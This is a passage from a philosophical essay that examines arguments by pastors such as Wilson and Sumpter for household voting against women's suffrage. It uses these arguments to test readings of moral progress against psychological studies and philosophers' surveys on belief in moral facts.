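2. The vote should represent the units that a nation consists of.
3. The head of a family is the person who should represent it.
4. Therefore the heads of families should vote, and other members should not.

The head is usually the husband, though Wilson accepts that a woman without one can be the head of her household.

Someone can accept the first premise and still reject the second, because a nation also consists of towns and churches, and these don't have votes. The argument would also deny the vote to a grown son who lives with his parents, since he is not the head of a household either, and most of its supporters would not want that. If Wilson would let the son vote but not his mother, he needs a reason that applies only to women, and he must again answer Condorcet's question about consistency.

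Toby Sumpter, a pastor allied with Wilson, revives the covered-interests argument. In *CNN Women Voting and Me*, he writes that women were better represented when households voted. He compares a husband to a senator, pointing out that women don't vote on bills in Congress and don't feel insulted that a senator does it for them. If a wife disagrees with her husband's choice, he says, they can talk about it, as she might write to her senator.

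But a voter can help remove a senator at the next election, in secret and without giving anything up, while a wife who wants a different representative would have to leave her marriage. The comparison works only if couples nearly always agree, and if they do, giving wives a separate vote would hardly change any election. Sumpter's better point is that the demand for a separate vote assumes that husbands fail to represent their wives, and he thinks laws built on this assumption weaken families. The Swiss study of women's suffrage and marriage gives him some factual support. Sumpter asks whether a reader who regrets the decline of marriage would give up the Nineteenth Amendment to reverse it, though he admits that this might not work. Someone could believe that it would work and still refuse, because they think wives are entitled to a say whatever the effect on the divorce rate.

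Sumpter also claims that American households voted as units for almost 150 years. Djupe and Walker reply that the Constitution never provided for this and that states gave the vote to individuals who met certain conditions. The closest American example of household voting is probably New Jersey before 1807, where, according to *Women Voting in New Jersey, 1776-1807*, widows and unmarried women could vote but wives could not. The state then excluded them too, so even women who headed their own households lost the vote.

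Other pastors rely on older claims about women's minds. Joel Webbon, who has worked with Wilson, wrote that women are more easily deceived than men, and Dale Partridge of Arizona wrote that they lack the emotional stability to vote. Evidence can count against such claims, which Mill and Condorcet answered long ago. Wilson's main argument is harder to answer with evidence, because he could accept everything psychologists have learned about women's abilities and still think that families rather than individuals should vote. So if both views are wrong, the factual-correction reading describes Webbon's error much better than Wilson's.

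Wilson isn't close to getting the Nineteenth Amendment repealed. Two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states would have to agree, and Baptist News Global notes that Americans have repealed only one amendment, the one that introduced Prohibition. Even after repeal, women would lose the vote only in states that passed laws excluding them. Wilson hopes to win people over by preaching and founding schools. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *The pastor who wants to repeal voting rights for women is becoming more mainstream* (2026), he thinks the Christian theocracy he wants is impossible today but might exist in 250 years.

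### If the change were undone

A reversal would count against Huemer's claim that attitudes seldom move back towards older values, but it wouldn't refute the discovery reading, because people can lose knowledge. In the 1790s the British navy began to give its sailors lemon juice, which prevents scurvy. It later switched to limes, which contain much less vitamin C, but steamships had made voyages so short that few people noticed the difference. By about 1900 many doctors blamed scurvy on tainted meat, and polar explorers were falling ill with it. The navy lost the cure partly because it had never understood why lemons worked.

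Something similar could happen to a moral truth. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill warned that a true opinion nobody has to defend becomes a "dead dogma", which people give up easily when somebody argues against it. If many of the people who told Djupe and Walker that they favoured repeal had never thought about the question, they would be an example.

On the revision reading, a reversal would mean that people had changed the meaning of "citizen" back to something like Diderot's. This could be progress or decline. Pragmatists would ask whether the change solved a problem, and whether everyone it affected had a real part in the decision. Wilson wants to proceed by persuasion, so he could in principle meet the second requirement. Suppose that in 2276 nearly all American women, after hearing both sides, prefer household voting. Condorcet would say they are giving up something they are entitled to.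 Kitcher would have to look harder at how they came to prefer it, especially at whether girls in that society grew up thinking public life was not for them.

He would also have a reason to be wary of the decision itself, because women who choose to give up the vote would then need other people's votes to get it back. A pragmatist who values trying things out should dislike experiments that take away some people's power to end them. Wives could still complain, as English wives could in 1850, but complaining alone would not restore their vote.

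The factual-correction reading would fit a reversal if people came to believe Webbon's claims about women again, but it would fit badly if they instead became convinced that the family is the proper unit of politics.

Wilson talks as if there are moral facts to discover. He thinks God designed the family, that there is a truth about who should represent it, and that Americans were "muddled" when they gave women the vote. He and Vickery agree that there is a moral fact here but disagree about what it is. So we can't tell whether someone supports women's suffrage from their belief in moral facts.

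### Do most people believe in moral facts?

Psychologists have studied whether people without training in philosophy think that moral claims are objective. For "The Psychology of Meta-Ethics" (2008), Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley gave university students a list of statements about facts, morality, social conventions and taste. The students said how much they agreed with each statement and whether it was true, false or a matter of opinion. The researchers then told them that somebody else disagreed, and asked whether that person must be mistaken or whether both could be right.

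On average, the students treated moral statements as nearly as objective as factual ones and far more objective than matters of taste. But their answers varied widely by moral issue. Most thought there was a right answer about robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, while few thought so about abortion. In later work, Goodwin and Darley found that people see a moral claim as more objective when they believe most others accept it. If that applies to women's suffrage, a modern American may think suffrage is objectively right partly because nearly everyone around her agrees, and someone in 1797 might have felt equally sure of an objective case against it.

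In "Folk Moral Relativism" (2011), Hagop Sarkissian and his colleagues changed the disagreement task by varying the culture of one of the two people who disagree. They described a man who kills his child because he finds the child unattractive, and told students that two individuals disagreed about whether this was wrong. When both individuals belonged to the students' own culture, most students said at least one of them had to be mistaken. Students were less sure when one came from an isolated tribe in the Amazon, and less sure still when one was an alien with very different values.

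Someone asked about Fox may call him mistaken if she pictures an Englishman much like a modern politician. If she pictures a man from a very different society, she may instead say that votes for women were wrong for his time and right for ours. A survey that asked people whether everyone in 1790 was mistaken about women's votes would therefore partly measure how foreign they found the eighteenth century.

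Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright doubt that the earlier experiments measured belief in objective morality. A participant may think there is a right answer about abortion but, being unsure what it is, say that neither side is mistaken. To avoid such confusions in "Anti-Realist Pluralism" (2020), they explained the main positions to their American participants, used exercises to check that people had understood them, and asked about morality in general as well as about particular issues. In two studies, about three quarters of the answers went against moral realism. Most people preferred views on which morality depends on a culture or an individual, or on which moral claims are neither true nor false, and many moved between such views from one question to the next.

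This result is surprising, given how people talk, and explaining the options may have influenced the answers. Someone who has never wondered what makes cruelty wrong could easily form a view during the experiment. Lance Bush and David Moss found in 2020 that most people, when asked to explain questions of this kind in their own words, didn't give the intended meaning. Perhaps many people have no settled opinion on these questions.

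### Objectivity and progress

In "Exploring Metaethical Commitments" (2014), Kevin Uttich, George Tsai and Tania Lombrozo measured how far people considered moral claims objective and how far they believed in moral progress. The two beliefs were related, but people could hold either without the other.

As we saw, Wilson believes in moral truths but thinks his country has been losing sight of them, while Kitcher believes in moral progress but rejects stance-independent moral facts. So we shouldn't conclude that someone who calls women's suffrage progress thinks it was a discovery. Many ordinary people don't seem to infer moral facts from progress, though that step is supposed to be obvious in the Simple Argument.

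### What philosophers think

David Bourget and David Chalmers received answers from 1,785 philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. About 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism, compared with 56% and 28% in a similar survey in 2009. Most of the philosophers worked in the English-speaking analytic tradition.

The survey didn't define "moral realism", which some philosophers use loosely. A more detailed question gives a better idea of what they believe:

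| View | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 32% |
| Non-naturalism | 27% |
| Constructivism | 21% |
| Expressivism | 11% |
| Error theory | 5% |

Naturalist realism is close to Railton's view, while those who hold the rationalist version of discovery are usually non-naturalists. Constructivists think that moral truths depend on what people would accept under suitable conditions, which resembles Kitcher's ideal conversation. Expressivists include Blackburn, and error theorists follow Mackie. Most respondents believe in stance-independent moral facts, but they are almost evenly divided over what those facts are. They would also disagree about whether women's claim to the vote depends on what the vote does for women.

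### Opinion as evidence

Some realists argue that since ordinary people experience morality as objective, we should assume that it is until someone shows otherwise. If Pölzler and Wright are right, the premise of this argument is false. The argument would be weak even if the premise were true. Mackie accepted the premise and still denied that there are moral facts. People are often wrong about the nature of things they handle every day. In experiments that Michael McCloskey and his colleagues published in 1980, many students thought that a ball shot out of a curved tube would keep curving, though most of them could presumably catch a ball. Similarly, people may be good at recognising unfair treatment without knowing what makes it unfair.

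For the same reason, the lay opinions that Pölzler and Wright found are weak evidence against realism. But they matter to philosophers who want to explain what ordinary people mean by "wrong" or "unjust". If most speakers don't intend to describe stance-independent facts, anyone who claims that their words refer to such facts needs to explain why speakers' intentions don't determine what the words refer to. Boyd's theory of how moral words refer is one attempt.

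Philosophers have studied the question, so their opinion deserves more weight. But we trust astronomers about eclipses because their predictions come true, and nobody can check a theory of moral facts that way. Philosophers also learn from one another and choose their own specialities, so their judgements are far from independent. The 62% support for realism is a reason not to dismiss it, and a modest reason to lean towards it.

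The revision reading is more closely tied to what people think, because Kitcher defines moral truth by what people would keep accepting as they made progress. But he means people who have heard from everyone affected and know the relevant facts. Most of the Americans who told YouGov that women should be allowed to vote have probably never had to defend that opinion to anyone who disagreed.
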